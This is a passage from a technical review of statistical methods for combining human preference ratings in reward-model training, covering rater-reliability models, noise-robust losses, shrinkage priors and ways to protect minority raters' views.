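In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a model that estimates the true labels and each rater's reliability together. According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), the model assumes that every item has one true label, that each rater has fixed probabilities of giving each response to each true label, and that raters make their errors independently. A common way to fit the model starts from provisional labels, such as the majority's, and measures how often each rater matches them. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to the reliable raters, and repeats both steps.

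If two labels are equally common and each rater is equally accurate on both, a vote from a rater with accuracy a adds ln(a/(1 − a)) to the log-odds of the chosen label. That amount is 2.2 at 90% accuracy, 0 at 50% and −1.4 at 20%, so a vote from a rater with 20% accuracy is evidence for the opposite label.

The Dawid–Skene model, which estimates how reliable each rater is, works well when each item has a correct label. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of them adversarial, with three votes per item. Majority vote recovered 81.2% of the true labels, and the Dawid–Skene model recovered 88.2%. On matters of taste, however, the model treats a consistent minority as bad raters, and someone who disagrees with the majority on most questions can get a negative weight.

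Later models refine the idea but still assume each item has one true label. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that GLAD gives each rater an ability and each item a difficulty, which allows for more errors on hard items. MACE assumes that a rater either gives the true label or "spams", answering from habit regardless of the item.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) adapts MACE so that each group of raters has its own true label for each item. Its simulations used 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority, and five votes per item. As the two groups disagreed about more items, the older models stayed accurate for the majority but became steadily worse for the minority. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels. Its estimates of raters' reliability correlated with their true reliability at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

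NUTMEG requires each annotator's group membership and enough votes from each group. With a 30% minority, five votes per item gave 92% accuracy for that minority, but a 10% minority would have needed more than fifteen. The model also assumes that members of a group agree with each other, so it can still misclassify a minority within the group as spammers. On real data, it improved predictions of how each demographic group rates politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

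Where demographics predict little, as in PRISM, researchers may have to group raters by behaviour. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters raters who tend to agree and takes the majority label within each cluster. This preserves a dissenting cluster's view, but a person who agrees with nobody still ends up in a cluster that outvotes them.

### Filters based on agreement

A simpler approach is to remove raters who disagree with others too often. This assumes that good raters agree. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, objects that a high agreement score may then reflect the removal of dissenters rather than the quality of the data.

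Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested such filters on two datasets with known spammers. In one, 123 people, 15% of them spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 crowd workers, 19% of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their work. The researchers scored raters with MACE and two measures of agreement, then removed those with the lowest scores.

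On the workers' survey, assuming that everyone was genuine was right 81% of the time, and no filter identified spammers more accurately. On the harm ratings, MACE and one of the agreement measures did slightly better than this assumption, but only when they removed few people. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5% of raters. Beyond that, every filter moved the average label further from the genuine raters' average.

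The filters failed because most spammers answered much like genuine raters, and the ones who stood out were unusually repetitive rather than random. Someone who always gives the most common answer often agrees with other raters, so an agreement filter may keep that person and remove a careful dissenter.

Filters on individual comparisons can make the same mistake. *PORT* (2026) describes a method that scores each comparison with an existing reward model and drops those with a low margin. If that reward model has learned the majority's taste, the method will tend to drop the minority's choices.

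Removing people who contradict themselves is easier to justify, but it also changes the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Part of that gap may come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The filter could therefore favour strict raters over equally sincere lenient ones.

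### Losses that resist noisy labels

Developers can also keep every comparison and change the training loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance reverses each recorded preference with the same probability ε. Write L for the usual loss on the recorded choice and L′ for the loss on the opposite choice. They compare two corrections:

conservative loss = (1 − ε)L + εL′

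robust loss = [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

The robust loss equals, on average, the loss that the unreversed labels would have given. Applied to the 70/30 split, the two losses move the best-fitting margin in opposite directions:

| Assumed error rate (ε) | Conservative loss: fitted share for A | Margin | Robust loss: fitted share for A | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 0.85 |
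| 0.1 | 66% | 0.66 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 62% | 0.49 | 83% | 1.61 |
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.32 | 100% | No limit |

The conservative loss shrinks the margin toward zero. The robust loss treats some of the votes for B as errors, and at ε = 0.3 it treats all of them that way. This is right if the 30 votes were mistakes but badly wrong if the voters meant them. Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε on held-out data, but held-out votes with the same 70/30 split can't show whether the votes for B were mistakes or real preferences.

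Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let ε vary between comparisons. They estimate it from the answers' lengths, how predictable the text is, and the rewards the model currently gives the two answers. They attribute errors to outside causes such as distraction or tampering, and ignore who made the choice. If the model currently gives the recorded choice a probability p, their loss multiplies that choice's usual influence on training by

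(1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε].

Suppose the training loss assumes that a fraction ε of preference labels are flipped, and p is the probability the reward model gives to the recorded choice. With ε = 0.2, a choice with a p of 90% keeps 73% of its influence on training, while one with a p of 10% keeps only 23%. Once the model has learned the majority's taste, the minority's choices get a low p. If the estimated ε exceeds one half, training teaches the model the opposite of the recorded preference.

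Reversing labels is central to *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), which divides the weight on each comparison between accepting the label, reversing it and treating it as a tie, depending on the language model's current margin. The method handles random errors well. After the researchers reversed 30% of the labels, a small model trained this way beat one trained normally on the original labels in 62% of comparisons on an 80-prompt test. The next-best method won 57%.

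But the method seems to reverse far more than the planted errors. When the researchers reversed only 5% of labels, about 27% of the total weight went to reversal. Cho and colleagues point out that the original data also contain mistakes and ambiguous pairs. The method also compares each margin with a running average, so a label that matches the model's ranking can still get some weight on reversal if its margin is below that average. Preferences that the model has barely learned are therefore at particular risk of reversal.

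Because the method could reinforce its own early mistakes, Cho and colleagues delay the corrections until training is under way. As a check, they show that the labels the method weights most heavily toward reversal often also conflict with a separate reward model's scores. But that reward model may have learned the same majority preferences, in which case its scores would conflict with the same minority's labels.

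### How stable are people's judgments?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice. Of 683 such pairs in PRISM, 20% had scores at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, 281 pairs were prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The scores were within 15 points in 71% of these pairs and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and zero to essentially the same request in different technical wording.

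Most repeated judgments in these data are therefore fairly stable, but a substantial minority are not. To see why, the researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given identical content scores at least 15 points apart. In 25 cases, they judged that the content gave no basis for a preference. For example, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, and only one case looked like a real but unsettled view. These figures cover only the inconsistent cases and depend on the researchers' reading of the content.

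Removing bad raters would not solve this problem, because inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks, and personal characteristics explained little about who was inconsistent. A person can have a firm view about a political answer and none about a greeting, so a developer would need to measure stability separately for different kinds of content.

Experts disagree too. Lamparth and colleagues measured clinicians' agreement on each question with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and found values from slightly below 0 to 0.8. These values don't show whether each clinician's own view is stable. The data could be used to check this, because eight people gave an average of 11.5 ratings per question, so some must have rated the same question more than once.

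To combine the ratings, Lamparth and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an offset and a slope for each clinician, shrinking the offsets toward 0 and the slopes toward 1. They also limited the slopes to between 0.5 and 2, so the model could not treat any clinician as holding the opposite view. This model always ranked the answer that the question's author considered best among the top three of five, while a plain Bradley–Terry model sometimes ranked it last. The final probabilities leave out the individual offsets and slopes, so they describe the experts as a group and not any dissenter.

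### Finding a correct minority

Two dissenting raters are much stronger evidence against random error than one. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) cites an estimate that two raters may be 100 times less likely than one to make a random mistake on the same item. This applies only if their mistakes are independent, and a confusing question could easily mislead both.

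Developers can also ask people to explain their labels. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), people labelled how two sentences were logically related, explained their labels, and later reviewed everyone's explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error only if nobody who had explained it still accepted their own explanation. This lets a lone dissenter keep a label they can still justify, and lets someone who misread the sentences withdraw theirs. *EVADE* (2025) explores whether language models could generate and check the explanations instead, which would be cheaper but might favour common reasons over unusual ones.

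When a question has a true answer, a correct minority can sometimes be identified from what people expect others to say. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly answered "yes" and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who answered "no" expected to be in the minority. "Yes" therefore got fewer votes than predicted, and the method correctly chose "no".

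Suppose that 60% of people would answer yes if a statement were false and 90% would if it were true. People know both figures but not which one applies, so their predictions of the yes share fall in between. If the statement is false, fewer people answer yes than predicted, so "no" wins with only 40% of the votes. Asking people how confident they are is not enough, as Prelec and colleagues show by constructing two questions with identical votes and confidence but opposite correct answers.

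The method's guarantee applies to a large group of honest, ideally rational people who understand how the votes would differ depending on which answer is correct. Even then, the method finds only the answer that best fits the group's evidence, and that evidence may be misleading. Across 490 real questions, it made 21% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and gave the method little information to use.

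The results for art prices show how a shared prior can mislead a group. For a painting worth $100,000, an average art professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each professional reasonably adjusted for the rarity of expensive works, so the same adjustment entered the vote once per person. With the surprisingly popular method, only about 25% of the votes were needed to classify a work as expensive.

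A developer could use this method for comparisons that depend on accuracy by adding one question to the rating task. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method to rankings. It uses partial votes and predictions because even five answers have 120 possible orders. But the method can't show that a taste is correct. If more people like formal answers than expected, that only means people underestimated how common the taste is.

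### Careless and malicious raters

Anything that protects unusual raters can also protect bad ones, who may be more numerous. Suppose 15% of raters are careless and 2% have rare preferences, and that a measure of agreement flags 30% of the careless raters and 60% of those with rare preferences. Then 79% of the flagged raters are careless, so a developer who protected everyone flagged would mostly protect noise. Noise can do considerable harm to a model. Xu and colleagues cite research in which a 10% increase in reversed preferences reduced a trained model's win rate by 30%.

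Questions with known answers can help separate careless raters from careful raters with rare preferences. Suppose the developer includes ten easy comparisons, puts the right answer on a random side each time, and requires at least eight correct choices. Someone who clicks at random passes 5.5% of the time, while a careful rater who errs on 5% of questions passes 98.8% of the time. Among the flagged raters who pass, about 83% now have rare preferences. People with unusual tastes must still agree with the expected answers, or the test will penalize them. Fleisig and colleagues also suggest using the time spent on the task and the rater's past record.

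Malicious raters are harder to catch, because they can pass these tests and then lie consistently. A coordinated group can supply plausible reasons and form its own cluster. Planting known preferences in the data tests whether a method can detect a minority, but not whether a real minority is sincere. A heavy-tailed prior would protect a convincing liar as much as an honest outlier. People can also manipulate the surprisingly popular method, helping their favoured answer by predicting that few others will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying raters under a scoring rule that makes honesty the best strategy, though this may not deter someone who cares more about the outcome than the payment.

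How much to protect unusual feedback also depends on whom a mistake would harm. Careless ratings mainly harm the rater if they affect only that person's own reward model, but they harm everyone if the model is shared. The developer of a shared model therefore has more reason to require evidence before giving an unusual rater extra weight.

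## Can the prior be changed to protect unusual cases?

A developer can change how far shrinkage moves an unusual rater's estimate without knowing whether that rater is right. The simplest protection is not to shrink at all. Hull and Kolesár (2026) explain in *Shrink Responsibly* that a unit's unshrunken estimate has the lowest worst-case error. Statisticians have developed several compromises that give up some of this protection to keep most of shrinkage's gain in average accuracy.

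### Limited translation

In the early 1970s, Efron and Morris proposed shrinking as usual but never moving an estimate more than D standard errors from the person's own average. If x is that average, the estimate moves toward μ by

the smaller of (1 − ω) × |x − μ| and D × √V.

In the baseball data the standard error is .066, so with D = 1 Clemente's estimate cannot fall below .334 (.400 − .066). The James–Stein rule gives him .294, and his later average was .346. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* estimates that the cap loses, on average, about 10% of the James–Stein rule's overall advantage.

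The cap also changes the estimates for four other players. It improves the estimate for Alvis, a weak hitter, and makes those for Robinson, Howard and Munson slightly worse. In that season it happened to lower the total squared error by about 15%, entirely because of Clemente and Alvis.

For someone very far from the target, the cap holds the bias at D√V, so the expected squared error levels off at (1 + D²)V instead of growing without bound. With D = 1, that is twice the expected squared error of the person's own average.

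The cap takes effect only when

|x − μ| > D × (τ² + V) / √V.

The right-hand side is smallest when V equals τ², where it is 2Dτ. With D = 1, the cap therefore never affects anyone whose own average is within two standard deviations (τ) of the target, no matter how many ratings they gave. It would seldom matter for the generosity offsets that Raj estimated from PRISM. For a rater with 46 ratings, it would apply only if their own offset were at least about 37 points from the average, which should be true of about one rater in a thousand.

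Ghosh and colleagues extend the cap to several quantities per person, such as a user's weights on a set of basis rewards. In their example with three quantities, a cap that would affect about half of all people gives up only 10% of shrinkage's reduction in average error. But their cap depends on a person's overall distance from the average, which can hide a single unusual taste. Someone who is three standard deviations from the average on one of ten independent weights, and a typical distance from it on the other nine, has an overall distance of about 4.2, compared with 3.2 for a typical person.

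### Heavy-tailed priors

The usual rule moves everyone by the same fraction because it assumes a normal prior. Tweedie's formula, which Koenker and Gu (2026), in *A Note on Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, use throughout, shows what other priors would do. If the noise is normal, the best estimate under any prior is

estimate = x + V × (slope of log f at x),

where f is the distribution of people's own averages, including the noise.

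Under a normal prior, f is normal with variance τ² + V. The slope of its logarithm is −(x − μ)/(τ² + V), so the estimate moves a fraction V/(τ² + V) = 1 − ω of the distance from x to μ.

The tails of a double-exponential prior fall by a constant factor with each additional point. Far from the target, the slope of log f is therefore nearly constant, so the move levels off at V/b, where b is the scale of the prior, much as it does under limited translation.

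The tails of a Cauchy prior fall much more slowly, roughly as the inverse square of the distance from μ. The slope of the log density is about −2/(x − μ), so the estimate moves toward μ by about 2V/(x − μ). The prior therefore has less influence on the estimate as a person's own average gets more extreme.

The table applies these priors to a rater with five ratings, on the usual 100-point scale with μ = 60, τ² = 100 and σ² = 500. Under each prior, half of the true averages lie within 6.7 points of 60.

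| Rater's own average | Normal prior | Normal prior, capped at D = 1 | Double-exponential prior | Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 64.9 | 64.3 |
| 80 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 70.9 |
| 90 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 81.3 |
| 100 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 89.7 | 93.8 |

Pericchi and Perez tried these priors on the baseball players. The last column compares the total squared error with that of the normal prior.

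| | Clemente | Munson | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prior | .290 | .245 | 100% |
| Double-exponential prior | .304 | .237 | 99% |
| Cauchy prior | .314 | .238 | 95% |
| Rest of season | .346 | .316 | – |

Pericchi and Perez conclude that heavy tails both protect Clemente and improve accuracy overall. But the improvement comes from Clemente's estimate. For the other 17 players, the Cauchy prior's total squared error is about 6% higher than the normal prior's, partly because it pulls Munson's estimate less far from his unlucky start. They also fitted models that estimate the prior's centre and spread along with everything else. Two of these models had a total error 7% below the normal prior's, but the more accurate of the two put Clemente at .291, almost the same as the normal prior's estimate.

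Only the three Cauchy-based models had 80% prediction intervals that contained Clemente's .346, but two standard measures of predictive fit slightly favoured the normal prior. Pericchi and Perez attribute this to flaws in the measures, but the differences were well within the margin of error, and 18 players are too few to settle which prior is right.

Using a heavy-tailed prior is equivalent to giving more weight to errors for exceptional people. A developer who believes in the normal prior, but weights each squared error by the ratio of the Cauchy density to the normal density, should report the same estimates as one who believes in the Cauchy prior. Under these weights, an error for someone three standard deviations from the mean counts about four times as much as an error for someone at the mean, and at four standard deviations it counts about 80 times as much. At two standard deviations,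 however, it counts only three-quarters as much, so this choice favours very unusual people over moderately unusual ones.

If the noise, rather than the prior, is heavy-tailed, the best rule shrinks extreme values more, because they are more likely to be errors. Koenker and Gu simulated data in which a fifth of the errors came from a distribution three times as wide as that of the rest. A method that assumed normal noise had a mean squared error of 1.00, while one that allowed for occasional large errors had 0.65. When all the noise was normal, the first method had a mean squared error of 0.44 and the second had 0.50. The better rule therefore depends on whether extreme averages come more often from unusual people or from bad data.

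### Restricted Bayes

Hodges and Lehmann suggested a more systematic compromise in 1952. Their rule has the lowest average error under the prior among rules whose expected error stays below a chosen limit for every possible true value. This is equivalent to assuming that the prior is right with probability 1 − ε, and that otherwise the true value comes from whichever distribution gives the rule the largest expected error.

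Koenker and Gu derive limited translation from a slightly simplified version of this problem, in which the unknown distribution can replace the observed averages directly instead of the true values behind them. The most damaging f is normal in the middle with exponential tails. By Tweedie's formula, the normal middle gives the usual proportional shrinkage, and the exponential tails shift the estimate by a constant amount, which is the cap. The exact solution to the original problem is smoother near the centre and oscillates slightly around the capped rule in the tails.

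One of their simulations has equal amounts of noise and true variation, as for a rater with five ratings. Rescaled to the 100-point scale, their average errors and formula for the worst case give these results:

| Assumed chance that the prior is wrong (ε) | Cap (D) | Average squared error if the prior is right | Largest expected squared error for any rater | Estimate for an own average of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
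| 0% | None | 50 | No limit | 70.0 |
| 5% | 0.99 | 53 | 198 | 70.1 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 55 | 165 | 71.9 |
| 20% | 0.61 | 60 | 137 | 73.9 |
| 40% | 0.39 | 69 | 115 | 76.1 |
| 100% (no shrinkage) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80.0 |

Assuming a 5% chance that the prior is wrong limits the worst-case error while raising the average error by only 3. Lowering that limit further raises the average error by increasingly large amounts.

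### A cap inside model training

A reward model is harder to cap than a batting average because training adjusts many parameters at once. Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, offer a way to do it for models in general. They train a separate model for each task and add a penalty of

λ × (distance between the task's parameters and a shared centre).

This method penalises a task's distance from the centre without squaring it, so the pull toward the centre is equally strong at any distance. A squared penalty, as in the method of Eldagla and colleagues, pulls harder the further a task is from the centre. When the task is to estimate an average, the estimate never moves more than λ from the task's own data. The method also limits the influence of outlying tasks when it estimates the centre, so a few extreme raters could not drag the centre toward themselves.

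However, any task whose own average is within λ of the centre gets the central value. With five ratings, μ = 60 and λ equal to one standard error, a rater who averages 80 gets 70, as under the usual rule, but one who averages 69 gets 60 instead of 64.5. This protects very unusual people but shrinks mildly unusual ones more than the usual rule does.

Duan and Wang prove an error limit for each task, whereas Stein's result limits only the total error. But their theorem uses a very large λ. For 1,000 raters it would be about 25 standard errors, or 250 points on a 100-point scale if each rater gives five ratings, so a developer would have to choose a smaller value by testing on held-out data. *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (2026) points out that existing guarantees of this kind assume that each task's data cover every relevant direction well. A short record of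 ratings seldom does, and the paper seeks guarantees that don't need this assumption.

There seem to be no published tests of capped shrinkage, heavy-tailed priors or restricted Bayes on reward models. Shen and colleagues come closest with a Dirichlet prior on a person's reward weights. In two of their three tasks they set it so that lopsided weights are more likely than balanced ones. They did not test how much this setting matters in their final experiments.

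### Why these methods do little when ratings are few

A rater with five ratings who averages 80 is 20 points above the target. The usual rule moves the estimate by 10 points, which is exactly one standard error, so a cap at D = 1 changes nothing. The double-exponential and Cauchy priors raise the estimate by only about a point. With other numbers of ratings, the usual move is less than one standard error, so the cap still has no effect. The move is 16.7 points with one rating, where the standard error is 22.4, and 4 points with 20 ratings, where the standard error is 5.

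These methods protect people whose data clearly conflict with the prior, but five ratings are rarely enough to show a clear conflict. In this population, 16% of raters would have an observed average at least 20 points from the target, but most of them would have a true average closer to the target than their observed one. For a rater whose true average is 80, the cap lowers the expected squared error only from 125 to 123.

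A tighter cap would help that rater more, but it would also leave more chance error in everyone else's scores. The cap of 0.39 standard errors in the table above raises the rater's estimate to 76, but it also raises the average squared error from 50 to 69. To help the rater without raising the average error, the developer needs a target closer to the rater's true average, or more ratings.

### Shrinking toward similar people

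George and colleagues improved the target by making it depend on a hospital's volume. If no recorded characteristic predicts people's preferences, a developer can instead infer groups from their choices and shrink each person toward the groups they seem to belong to. With a mixture prior, the estimate is

sum over groups of (probability of belonging to the group) × (shrunken estimate using that group's target and variance).

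In the earlier example, where 10% of raters had a true average of 90 and the rest had 56.7, a single normal prior gave an average squared error of 50. If the developer knew the two groups' averages and sizes, a mixture prior would reduce this to about 21. The minority's error would fall from 250 to about 129, and the majority's from 28 to about 9. A rater who averages 90 over five ratings would then get an estimate of 89 instead of 75.

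A developer who doesn't want to specify the number of groups can use a nonparametric prior, by choosing the one that makes the observed averages most probable. Koenker and Gu tested this with a noise variance of 1. When half the true values were −2 and half were 2, the best proportional shrinkage had an error of 0.80. The nonparametric prior had an error of about 0.34 with 100 people and 0.28 with 1,000, close to the best possible. When the true values followed a normal distribution, the nonparametric prior's error with 100 people was about 0.57, compared with 0.50 for the correct normal prior. Hull and Kolesár found little benefit from nonparametric priors when estimating how much schools in Charlotte, North Carolina, improve test scores, once they accounted for the link between a school's effectiveness and the precision of its estimate.

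Groups are harder to infer from comparisons than from scores. *MoPLEx* (2026) explains that if each of k groups has its own Plackett–Luce model, rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer answers cannot tell the groups apart. Two groups therefore require rankings of at least four answers, so isolated pairs are not enough. Linking each person's comparisons makes the problem easier, because the groups then also differ in which choices occur together.

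Several developers have tried grouping raters when training reward models. Lee and colleagues' prior with several learned centres improved accuracy, as described earlier. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) trains one reward model for each cluster of raters, a compromise between a shared model and one for each person. *MiCRo* (2025) uses a mixture of Bradley–Terry models in which the weight on each group depends on the prompt, so a person can agree with different people on different subjects.

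Noisy estimates can also put people in the wrong groups if a developer estimates each person's preferences before forming the groups. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) instead refines the groups and their reward models together, as MaxMin-RLHF does. With 30 users who each gave 50 pieces of feedback, this method recovered groups with similar preferences better than methods that first fitted each user separately.

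Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, study how similar two people should be before a model pools their data. Their limit on the loss from imperfect choices is proportional to

√d × (1 + γ√N₁) / √λ,

where d is the number of preference weights, γ is the largest difference allowed between people in a cluster, N₁ is the number of borrowed comparisons from people who actually differ, and λ measures the information about the least-covered preference. A looser threshold adds information but also adds bias. On synthetic data and comparisons of Reddit summaries, their method's loss was 61% lower than that of k-means, a standard clustering method. They don't show whether people in small clusters gained as much as others.

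### Groups too small to find

Suppose the group with a true average of 90 has only 5 members among 1,000 raters, and everyone else's true average is 56.7. With five ratings each, about four members of the minority will average above 80, and so will about ten members of the majority, by luck. Luck alone could easily produce 14 such raters, so it would be hard to tell from the data that a second group exists. If the minority had 100 members, about 84 of them would average above 80, and the group would be obvious.

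Members of a group that the model fails to identify may be worse off than under a single normal prior, because raters differ less within a cluster than across the whole population, which lowers the own-data weight. Suppose a rater with five ratings is placed in the main cluster, which is centred on 60 with a variance of 25 instead of 100. ω then falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and if the rater's average is 80, the estimate is 64 instead of 70.

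Even when clustering works well, people with little data are the most likely to be put in the wrong group. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026) infers both the number of groups and their members. In simulations with three groups, it inferred the right number in 26 of 30 datasets in one scenario and 28 of 30 in another. Most of the raters placed in the wrong group had given very few preferences.

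Splitting the population into known subgroups has a similar drawback, because each prior is then based on fewer people. *Nonparametric empirical Bayes biomarker imputation and estimation* (2023) suggests that one flexible prior for everyone may work better when the subgroups are small. In *Multi-task learning via robust regularized clustering with non-convex group penalties*, Okazaki and Kawano (2024) propose a method that clusters tasks and identifies those that fit no cluster. Applied to raters, this method could keep someone with unique preferences out of the nearest group if their data were clear enough.

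Some evidence suggests that models can work well for small groups they have identified. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates users into a majority and a minority, then looks for subgroups within each. Its predictions of satisfaction were more accurate for some small subgroups than for the largest ones. But no fixed set of groups covers people whose preferences were absent from the training data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that separate reward models for known types of people predict these people's preferences poorly, and proposes a single model that adapts to a few examples of each person's choices.

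### Collecting more data where it matters

Collecting more ratings from a person reduces the bias whether or not anyone else shares their preferences. For a rater with a true average of 80 and a target of 60, going from 5 ratings to 45 reduces the bias from 10 points to 2. Collecting that many from everyone would be expensive, so the developer has to choose which raters to ask for more.

The two-group mixture prior helps with this choice, but a normal prior doesn't, because after five ratings it gives every rater the same remaining variance of 50, however unusual their scores. Under the mixture prior, a rater who averages 57 almost certainly belongs to the majority and has a remaining variance of less than 1. A rater who averages 80 is about equally likely to belong to either group and has a variance of about 280. If five more ratings also average 80, the probability that this rater is in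 the minority rises to 90%. Some of the raters a developer selects this way will turn out to be ordinary, but the new ratings will show that too.

The developer must also choose which comparisons to show. Liu and colleagues select the pairs of answers that are most informative about the preference a person's existing data cover least. They prove that when a record is very unbalanced, one such comparison can be worth up to d ordinary ones, where d is again the number of preference weights. In their experiments, each method started with 20% of the data and collected 500 more comparisons. Selecting those comparisons with their method reduced the loss by 58% compared with choosing them at random. Shenfeld and colleagues use a similar idea to choose questions for new users.

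A system designed to please the average user may not ask users about their preferences at all. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models a chatbot that can either guess a user's preferences or ask about them. Users fall into two groups with opposite preferences, and each user has a small chance of differing from their group on any given feature. A user's benefit is the number of features the chatbot gets right minus the number of questions it asks.

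Suppose there are ten features, people depart from their group on 10% of them, and the minority is 5% of users. A chatbot that asks nothing and always follows the majority gets these results, compared with one that asks two questions and treats the user as a minority member only if both answers suggest it:

| | Majority's average benefit | Minority's average benefit | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
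| No questions | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.6 |
| Two questions | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.1 |

Asking users no questions gives the best average outcome, even though the system then guesses only one feature in ten correctly for the minority. Park and colleagues find that a designer who gives more weight to inequality between users should ask more questions. The burden on the majority depends on how much people dislike answering, and in the model one question is as bad for a user as one wrong guess. If answering were less of a burden than that, asking questions could benefit the minority without lowering the average.
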